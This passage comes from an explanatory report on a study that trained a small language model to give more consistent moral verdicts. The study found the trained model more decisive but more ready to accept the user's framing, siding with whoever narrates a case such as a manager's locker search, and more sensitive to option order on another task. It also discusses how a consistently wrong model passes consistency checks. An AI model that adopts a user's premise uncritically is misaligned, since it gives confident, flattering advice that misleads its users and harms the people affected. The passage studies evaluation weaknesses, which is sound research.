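The trained model was more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it accepted users' framing more often. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may adopt the premise in the prompt because it is the easiest one available. In the locker case, a manager who asks how to explain "a necessary search" might get confident advice that doesn't address whether the search was necessary.

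A developer who checked only the model's moral choices would have missed that the training made it more sensitive to order on another task. When the model had to choose the better of two arguments written by people, reversing their order changed its preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

The researchers count siding with the narrator as a failure of validity, but it is also an inconsistency. If the model says the search was justified when the manager tells the story, but wrong when the employee tells it, the two verdicts conflict. So part of the result shows that improving consistency on one relation can leave another unchanged, as in the forecasting experiment. The fables are a measure more independent of consistency because each has a reference answer, although identifying a fable's moral may test reading as much as moral judgement.

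The evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. Two other versions, one trained on invented dilemmas and one in which the training also shaped the model's private reasoning, became similarly consistent but no less inclined to side with the narrator. The study shows that consistency can improve without better judgement, but it doesn't show that training for consistency makes judgement worse, because none of the training rewarded consistency directly.

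The objection that a consistently bad model passes every check is therefore correct, and more checks solve only part of the problem. Retelling the story from the other side would expose a model that always sides with the narrator, but not one that always sides with the locker's owner. To detect the second model, someone has to judge whether its verdicts are right, starting with cases where the answer is clear, such as one in which a manager plants stolen goods in the locker. Clear cases can also show whether a repair makes other verdicts worse. The Gemma model was most consistent under reordering when its prompt included the four examples, but it then classified 32 of 587 clear moral scenarios as irresolvable, up from five before.
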